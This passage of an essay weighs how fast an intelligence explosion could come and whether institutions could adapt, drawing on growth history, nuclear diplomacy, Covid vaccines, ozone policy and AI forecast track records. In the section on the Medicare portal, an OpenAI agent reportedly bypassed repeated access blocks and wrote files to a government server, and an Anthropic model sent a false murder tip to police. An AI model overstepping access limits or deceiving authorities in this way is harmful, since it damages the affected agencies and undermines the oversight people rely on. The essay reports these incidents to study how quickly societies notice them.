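If fast change is ordinary, it should be visible in economic growth, but growth in rich countries has been steady. Charles Jones shows in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, doubling about every 35 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of them changed the long-run rate much. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that growth averaged below 3% a year even during the Industrial Revolution, though it was new for growth to continue for decades.

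This is good evidence that a major invention need not cause an economic explosion, but weaker evidence about automated research. Throughout the period, rich countries kept adding researchers and educating people for longer, but growth stayed at about 2% because ideas were getting harder to find. Nobody has observed what happens when the number of capable researchers rises a thousandfold in a few years.

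Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated. Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. For most of history, better technology mainly produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. If the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size P, then

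dP/dt = k·P²

where k is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so this equation has a mathematical singularity too.

Kremer found that, until the twentieth century, population tended to grow faster when it was larger. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The comparison covers only four regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as population.

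The loop broke when people became richer and chose to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can argue that AI would restore the loop, because a company can spend its profits on chips and run more automated researchers. This argument is serious because it explains both the old acceleration and the steady growth since, and identifies what would have to change for acceleration to return. But the people in Kremer's model could also build, farm and experiment, while automated researchers would supply only ideas, so bottlenecks in the rest of the economy could limit them more.

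Robin Hanson, another economist, describes growth as a series of jumps rather than Kremer's smooth curve. He estimates in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The two transitions made growth roughly 250 and 67 times as fast. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions can suggest that a third is possible, but they provide very little evidence about when it would come or what would cause it.

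The data for all of this are poor. Estimates of the world's population run from about 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC, and from about 170 million to 400 million for the year 1. Depending on the figures used, the population doubled on average every 1,200 to 2,400 years or so between those dates. Estimates of ancient output are worse, because researchers infer them largely from population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the early data are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated steadily over thousands of years. He suggests there may have been little more than one great speed-up, around the Industrial Revolution.

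Even one large change in growth rates in the past refutes the idea that they never change much. That change took generations, however, so it is no precedent for a change within months.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent for an abrupt jump in technology. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than a thousand times that of the largest conventional bombs of the war. Seven years later, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Slow adoption did not delay the atomic bomb's effects, because one government developed it in secret and needed only a few aircraft to use it.

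Control of nuclear weapons came slowly and remained incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, dates from 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. By then the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The treaty did not stop the two countries from building most of the roughly 70,000 warheads that existed in the mid-1980s. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975.

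Optimists are right that people avoided the worst despite having no experience with such weapons. Pessimists are also right that people were lucky during the 25 years it took to build the main treaty, and no one can count on being that lucky again.

Kapoor and Narayanan think comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads people. Enforcing the rules on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was possible only because a bomb requires enriched uranium or a similar material that is hard to produce. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and competitors match the best models within months. The nuclear rules also did not need rebuilding every few years, whereas AI keeps changing. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer the comparison with nuclear power. Nuclear power never produced the same kind of arms race, because a country that cut corners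 on safety would suffer much of the damage itself.

They are right about a finished model, which is a file that someone can copy. But an intelligence explosion would need enough chips to run and test the work of millions of automated researchers. Few organisations have that many, and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments might be able to limit who can attempt an explosion even if they couldn't limit who uses older models. Governments would still have trouble seeing what the chips were doing, and better software would steadily reduce the number of chips required.

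An atomic explosion is also impossible to miss. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, while people disagree about whether existing systems already count as artificial general intelligence. They take this as a sign that no single moment will matter much. It could equally mean that a dangerous change would come without a shared and undeniable demonstration, which is what helped nuclear diplomacy most. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) also expects AI to enter international politics more like earlier technologies that don't work by physical force than like the bomb.

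### Why the comparison decides so much

Someone who compares AI with electricity will expect decades of adjustment, while someone who compares it with nuclear weapons will worry about next year, even if they agree on all the facts. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Roman poet Lucretius's remark that a small river looks mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one. Similarly, people who judge the future by the biggest change they know of will be right nearly every time, but they will miss the first change that exceeds it.

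The same historical record can give very different estimates of the chance that growth will jump again in the next two decades. On Hanson's account, growth has jumped twice in about 12,000 years. That is one jump every 6,000 years, so the chance is about 1 in 300. The estimate is much higher if we count doublings of the world economy instead of years. The hunting and farming eras each lasted about eight doublings. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, or nearly seven doublings, and at recent rates the next will take a little over 20 years. The chance of a jump during that doubling is about 1 in 8. Changing the unit made the estimate nearly 40 times as high, and neither calculation used any information about AI.

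Specific evidence, where it exists, should outweigh the comparison. General scepticism has been a poor guide to AI's abilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by Williams, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI did so. Sceptics have been more accurate about social effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, forecast the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor judge his forecast eerily accurate about the technology but not about its effects on society, and Kokotajlo has conceded that it was wrong about society.

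We could therefore reasonably use the fast comparison inside AI companies and the slow one for most of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing the two worldviews, because each has its own account of cause and effect. But they also say that invention and diffusion are stages that run at different speeds, which allows for using both comparisons. The difficulty is that a fast-moving AI company can affect people outside it before they have adopted its technology.

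Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about all of it. Their favourite evidence, surveys of how many hours people spend using AI at work, could look ordinary for months after an intelligence explosion had begun, because the systems involved would not yet be on sale.

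## Human adaptive capacity

If surveys of AI use missed the start of an intelligence explosion, people would lose months before they began to respond. Whether they could make up that time would depend on their adaptive capacity, the ability of people and institutions to notice a change, decide on a response and carry it out in time. People who fear an explosion assume this ability is limited, while those who expect to cope assume it grows when needed, but neither group has measured it.

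### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

A society can notice a danger quickly and still be very slow to act on it. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007, 57 years after the evidence was published.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treat the stages as a cycle. People identify a risk, compare possible responses, put the best ones in place, and measure whether they worked and what risk is left. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability that has already spread, as opposed to stopping developers from building or releasing it. For example, criminals might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The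 company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents among its files so that thieves can't trust what they steal.

Bernardi and colleagues call the ability to go through this cycle "resilience". The word more often has a narrower meaning. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), for example, quotes a definition of it as the ability of communities to "cope with external stresses and disturbances". In this narrower sense, a hospital with a backup generator is resilient to a power cut, while one that hears of attacks on the power grid and buys a generator before its own supply fails has adaptive capacity.

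Habituation differs from adaptation because people get used to a problem without making it less harmful. Someone who has received twenty notices about leaked passwords may stop reading them and feel calmer, even though the passwords are still for sale. Habituation also makes the next warning easier to miss, and surveys of public alarm cannot distinguish it from adaptation.

### From future shock to adaptation buffers

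The American writer Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that people can take only so much change in a given time before they become disoriented or ill. He compared the effect to culture shock, except that people cannot go back to the society they knew. To show how recent most change was, he divided the past 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years and noted that people had lived in caves for 650 of them.

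Toffler relied on research linking illness to recent life changes, such as a new job or a divorce. The link was weak. In a study of about 2,500 American sailors, the correlation was roughly 0.12, so life changes accounted for less than 2% of the differences in illness. People have since taken up personal computers, the internet and smartphones without the mass breakdown he feared.

Experts disagree about how resilient people will be once AI is much more advanced. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), 45% of the 386 experts surveyed expected people to be only a little resilient or not at all, while about half expected them to be at least somewhat resilient. Most thought that individual "grit" would not be enough and that institutions would have to change first.

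David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the best-known account of why institutions struggle to control new technology. When a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing course is expensive. A city in 1900 could easily have restricted cars, but nobody could have predicted the suburbs and smog of 1960. Between these two points there may be a period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. Fast progress could shorten or eliminate that period. Collingridge advised choosing options that people can correct later without much difficulty or expense.

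A related difficulty is that technology changes faster than the law, which legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call the pacing problem. In 1986, the US Congress let the police obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when hardly anyone kept messages on a server for that long. Webmail later made it normal to keep them indefinitely, but Congress left the rule in place. Judges can adapt old laws without waiting for new ones, but it was 2010, 24 years after the law passed, before a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant.

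Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the first model with a given dangerous ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model can often run on a good home computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns enough soil. In her view, trying to keep an ability from everyone forever would become more invasive each year and still fail. But the delay before an ability spreads gives defenders an "adaptation buffer", a period in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

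To lengthen this adaptation window, Toner suggests that developers delay wide release of the ability or that forecasters recognise earlier that it is coming. Toner does not promise that this will be enough, and does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats, economic disruption and a risk of losing control of AI all arrive within a few years. The adaptation window also offers little protection from a misaligned system inside an AI company, because such a system can do harm before anyone else has a copy.

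### What each side assumes

Much of the disagreement about adaptation stems from four assumptions. Each column of this table shows the views that one conclusion depends on, though few writers hold every view in a column.

| Question | Assumed by those who expect people to fall behind | Assumed by those who expect people to cope |
|---|---|---|
| Do institutions speed up when they need to? | Only a little, because people still think, argue and vote at the same speed | Yes, because emergencies release money, staff and new rules |
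| Does AI help defence as much as attack? | No, because defence needs more physical work and more people's cooperation | Yes, especially if defenders get the best AI first |
| Must people suffer harm before they learn? | Usually, and the first harm may be enormous | Often, but early harms will be small enough to learn from |
| Can people undo their mistakes? | Not always | Nearly always, at some cost |

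The last two questions are linked because people can learn from harm only if they can repair the damage. Bernardi and colleagues warn that leaving a danger unchecked even for a while could cause damage that is hard to reverse. Sudden mass unemployment, for instance, could destabilise a society so badly that it could no longer carry out the measures that would have worked at the start.

Whether defence can keep pace with attack probably varies by field. Chan and colleagues think it could in computer security, since both are largely digital, but that slow human organisations could hold defenders back. Intelligence agencies seem to expect attackers and defenders to race each other. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the Australian, British, Canadian, New Zealand and US security agencies warned that security measures could become outdated in months rather than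 years. They urged defenders to use AI because attackers already do.

### How a window of six months becomes 18 days

Suppose a leading company's model learns to find dangerous flaws in hospital software, and six months later models that anyone can download can do the same. If hospitals need six months to protect themselves, they will finish just in time.

If the leading company and its followers both progress ten times as fast, the followers close the same gap in a tenth of the time, and the adaptation window shrinks to about 18 days. If AI also makes half of the hospitals' work ten times faster, such as finding the flaws and writing the repairs, that half shrinks from three months to nine days. The other half, such as testing old equipment and arranging for wards to do without it, still takes three months. The whole defence therefore takes 3.3 months, which leaves the hospitals exposed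 for about 2.7 months after the window closes.

The result depends heavily on how fast the followers move. Once the leader has an ability, the leader's speed no longer affects the window. If the followers keep to the old pace, they still need six months, and the hospitals finish with 2.7 months to spare.

| Leader's pace | Followers' pace | Share of the defence that AI makes 10 times faster | Adaptation window | Defence takes | Hospitals finish |
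|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | None | 6 months | 6 months | Just in time |
| 10 times | 10 times | 50% | 18 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 months late |
| 10 times | 10 times | 90% | 18 days | 1.1 months | 16 days late |
| 10 times | 3 times | 50% | 2 months | 3.3 months | 1.3 months late |
| 10 times | Normal | 50% | 6 months | 3.3 months | 2.7 months early |

With half of the defence sped up, the hospitals finish in time only if the followers progress less than about 1.8 times as fast as before. Followers could achieve that fairly small speedup by copying published methods, stealing a model or using the leader's released models in their own research. A leader that kept its methods and best models to itself would slow them down.

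But if followers stay slow, nobody else could match or check the leader's abilities for years. After six months at ten times the followers' pace, the leader would be about five years ahead of them. Defenders would have that long to prepare for each new ability before it spread, but until then only one company would have it. Measures that protect society from widespread misuse can therefore make it more dependent on whoever leads.

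Forecasting could help the hospitals start sooner, as Toner suggests, but forecasting also becomes harder. In the second row of the table, the hospitals would have to start 2.7 months before the leader's model gained the ability. With progress ten times faster, that means predicting more than two years of progress at the ordinary pace. General preparations that don't depend on a forecast, such as replacing equipment that nobody can repair, are easier to start early.

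### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what a tenfold acceleration might be like by asking readers to imagine that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima early the next year. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

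Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if Kennedy and his advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If people also thought, argued and negotiated ten times as fast, a century of technological change compressed into a decade would feel like the real century. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would give laws and treaties a tenth of the attention they actually received, and would have little time to learn from one mistake before facing the next decision.

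The comparison exaggerates how closely the century's decisions would have been packed together, because many arose only after people had built something. Ideas might have come ten times faster in the 1920s, but the Soviet ships that carried missiles to Cuba would not have sailed ten times faster, and people would still have needed factories to make penicillin and concrete to build motorways. Software and a few weapons would have arrived with much less delay, and they could do harm before the factories and hospitals that might help people cope were ready.

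MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers might help significantly, but that people have to make some decisions before an intelligence explosion, such as agreeing to share power afterwards. Countries have a reason to sign such an agreement while none of them knows who will lead, but a country that is already far ahead has much less to gain from signing.

### Designing a vaccine and delivering it

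The Covid-19 pandemic is good evidence on whether institutions speed up under pressure. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. On 8 December, Britain became the first country to give a fully tested Covid vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, outside a trial.

The Covid vaccines took eleven months to develop. The previous record, set by the mumps vaccine in 1967, was about four years. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines would work, and regulators examined results as they came in instead of waiting for the complete file. The speed of adaptation is therefore not fixed, and institutions can move more than four times as fast as their previous best when they have to.

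However, better design would not have removed the limits on this speed. Vaccine design took two of the 332 days between the genome's publication and the first British dose. If an AI system had done it in a second, the first patient might have had her injection two days earlier, on 6 December. The rest of the time went on trials, manufacturing and approval. Delivery took even longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

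The rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines depended partly on earlier research. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and the method behind the fastest vaccines had taken decades to develop. The response to an entirely unfamiliar threat might have been slower.

Much of the emergency effort displaced other work. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF reported that 23 million children missed routine vaccines in 2020, 3.7 million more than the year before. A society that can rush one response may not be able to rush five at once, as the compressed century would require. The response was fast, but the WHO estimates that the pandemic still caused about 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021.

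### Acting before the worst happens

People sometimes act before they have suffered much harm. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and later tightened the limits several times.

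The Montreal Protocol worked. Governments signed it before scientists were sure what had caused the Antarctic ozone loss, and before most of the skin cancers it prevented would have occurred. This is strong evidence that governments can act before a catastrophe. But the treaty came 13 years after the warning about CFCs. American satellites had recorded the low ozone levels, but software flagged them as probable errors. Since CFCs stay in the air for decades, scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

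It also helped the ozone negotiators that a handful of companies made most CFCs and some of them expected to profit from selling the replacements. AI negotiators may lack this advantage because, although only a few companies make the most advanced AI, no replacement on the market would earn them as much.

The year-2000 bug is an even clearer case of people acting in advance. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read "00" as 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, but most organisations began serious work only in the 1990s. They spent $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, according to common estimates, and very little failed on 1 January 2000.

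People disagree about how much of that success came from the spending. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the money probably went on faults that organisations could have repaired afterwards. The case still shows that thousands of organisations can carry out tedious technical work before a deadline, but they knew the exact date years ahead, and an intelligence explosion would have no such date.

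### Sixty years of slow wages

People who say that societies adapted to the Industrial Revolution usually mean the societies that existed at the end of it. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output. Some historians find faster wage growth in the early period, but few dispute that wages lagged behind output for a long time.

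A weaver who started work in 1790 was probably dead before most of the gains from industrialization reached workers' pay. Parliament didn't pass the first effective law limiting children's hours in textile factories until 1833, half a century after the first large cotton mills. Britain did adapt over 120 years, but that did little for the people who lived through the first half of the change.

Both sides of the dispute can cite the delay. Those who expect people to cope can point out that wages did catch up and that workers eventually won the vote. Skeptics can reply that factories needed workers, but an economy run by AI systems might not.

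### The Medicare portal and the police tip

Two incidents in 2026 tested the noticing stage. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) uses press reports and OpenAI's own account to reconstruct what happened next.

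| Date | Event | Time since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets in | – |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion | About 8 weeks |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 days |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 days |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber intelligence service | 89 days |
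| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 days |

More than half of the delay passed before anybody noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted it to review older records. This supports the view that people learn from harm and the hope that one incident can reveal others. OpenAI then waited almost four weeks to disclose it because it wanted to finish its investigation first, and has since said that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

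Slow reporting predates AI agents. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, Services Australia reported 165 serious data breaches to the privacy regulator between mid-2018 and mid-2025, 71% of them at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI's four weeks were quick by comparison. The public cannot expect an institution that takes 50 days to report its own breaches to respond to someone else's within 18 days.

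In the other, smaller incident, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

Both incidents were minor, and both companies had the records they needed to find them sooner. They were slow because nobody was looking for that kind of behaviour. AI monitors that read records as they come in could shorten this delay from weeks to minutes, so noticing incidents is probably the stage that AI can speed up most. But OpenAI had to contact Services Australia through a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and faster monitoring would not have changed that. If progress were ten times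 faster, 96 days would bring more than two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

### Weaknesses in encryption

The response to a discovery in cryptography went much better. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public and withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery.

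On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies backed the advice that night. British officials had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and the next day they confirmed that it was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that they would move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

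Several things made this easier than the Medicare case. The companies were deliberately testing what their models could do to encryption, so they found the weaknesses before anyone is known to have used them, and they knew which agencies to tell. A replacement already existed because the US standards agency, concerned about quantum computers rather than AI, had begun looking for one in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Around 70% of British internet traffic uses post-quantum encryption, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

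The rest will still take years. Britain has kept its target of moving its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government had already brought its deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Some equipment cannot take updates, and operators of power and water systems may lack the staff or money to replace it. If a less careful developer's model found the same weaknesses in December 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished by then, but Britain's deadline would be three years away. Nobody outside the companies and a few governments can judge how likely this is, because the details are secret.

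Some of the damage may already be permanent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it once they have the means. New encryption cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied. For secrets that matter for decades, such as the names of informants, the time to adapt may have run out before anyone found the weakness.

Acting fast is also risky, because organisations that hurry to install the new standards could have to replace them again. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of these standards. It found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, says that cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to" and asks organisations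 to keep pace. Security specialists want organisations to record where they use encryption and to build systems that let them change it without disrupting everything else. This costs more at first but would make a wrong choice much cheaper to correct, as Collingridge recommended in 1980.

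## What people expect and what each view recommends

Preparing for an intelligence explosion means spending money before knowing whether one will happen, much as organisations pay to make their systems easy to change before they know whether they will need to change them. How much to spend depends on how likely an explosion is and how soon it might come, so it matters whether the people who forecast one tend to expect it too confidently or too early.

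### Early dates

People can overestimate how soon a technology will arrive, how powerful it will be, or how much it will change. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, so the forecast was much less accurate about jobs than about software.

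The founders of the idea set their dates too early. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

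Company leaders have missed dates too. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five of the 12 prominent predictions it tracked. Only one had come true, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast and three about 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Five forecasts is a small sample, and prominent predictions tend to be bold. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so the forecast about code may have been only about a year off at that company.

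### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

The results differ when forecasters answer a fixed list of questions in advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including Todd's own forecasts as a member of an expert panel.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
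| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

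Todd's two test forecasts were more optimistic than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. At the same ratio, something they expect in a year would take one to three years.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread low scores. On tests like these, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will soon predict scores that are too low.

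These misses are not independent evidence, because most of the questions are about verifiable tasks, and one unexpected improvement in training could have pushed results past several forecasts at once. Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

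The complaint that AI forecasts are hype no longer holds for forecasts of test scores, though it is more justified for forecasts of social effects. Neither track record includes a forecast that an intelligence explosion would happen by a date that has now passed.

### *AI 2027* against events

The best-known forecast of an explosion is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its scenario, a leading company fully automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Its writers thought this sequence the most likely, but their median forecasts were later. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo saw an even chance that AI could match top humans at nearly everything by 2028, while Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both put that date at 2031. In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project gave a range of two to ten years for the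 start of a self-improvement loop.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, the number that matters most for an intelligence explosion. If the 65% pace continued, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

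The estimate rose to 75% in July with more data, and the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90% in August. This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, though the writers are grading their own work and had to choose how to combine very different measures.

Their dates have moved back and forth. Later in 2025, the three medians slipped to 2030, 2035 and 2033. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of that change came from new measurements, and part from Kokotajlo's judgement that AI would need to handle year-long tasks, instead of three-year ones, before it could replace programmers. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a date that depends this much on one person's sense of what is required is not very firm.

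The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All six of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

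They support the 2027 date with several calculations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automated work gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed gives mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on data from the same company over the same few months.

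Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. An apparent speed-up that unlikely means either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly revise the model, while sceptics question the measurement.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic had twice the experimental computing power its old trend implied, one model predicts that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI.

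Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so this figure excludes the earlier gains from AI. The true speed-up is probably between 1.3 and seven times.

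*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with what AI does inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation of METR's measure implied that by September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work, which works out to about 12 minutes.

This gap is serious, but 80% reliability is a harsh standard for messy work. If a fifth of real tasks were impossible for anyone, because of missing data or a confused request, no AI could meet it at any task length. Naam also has no comparable figures for Anthropic, the company whose acceleration started the argument. The comparison is better evidence that people misuse test results than that AI research isn't speeding up.

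Even if METR is right, the report is stronger evidence for early automation than for an explosion afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner and a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Tadepalli adds that AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to become superhuman at other things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. His estimate seems a more reasonable reading of one company's figures than treating 2027 as the expected date.

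### Why test scores are a poor guide to lost control

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes three periods: the time until AI has some ability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until people can no longer alter the outcome. Almost every forecast that anyone has scored is of the first kind. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions about test results, revenue, computing power and the usefulness of agents. People lose control later in the story, so the predictions' good score doesn't cover that part.

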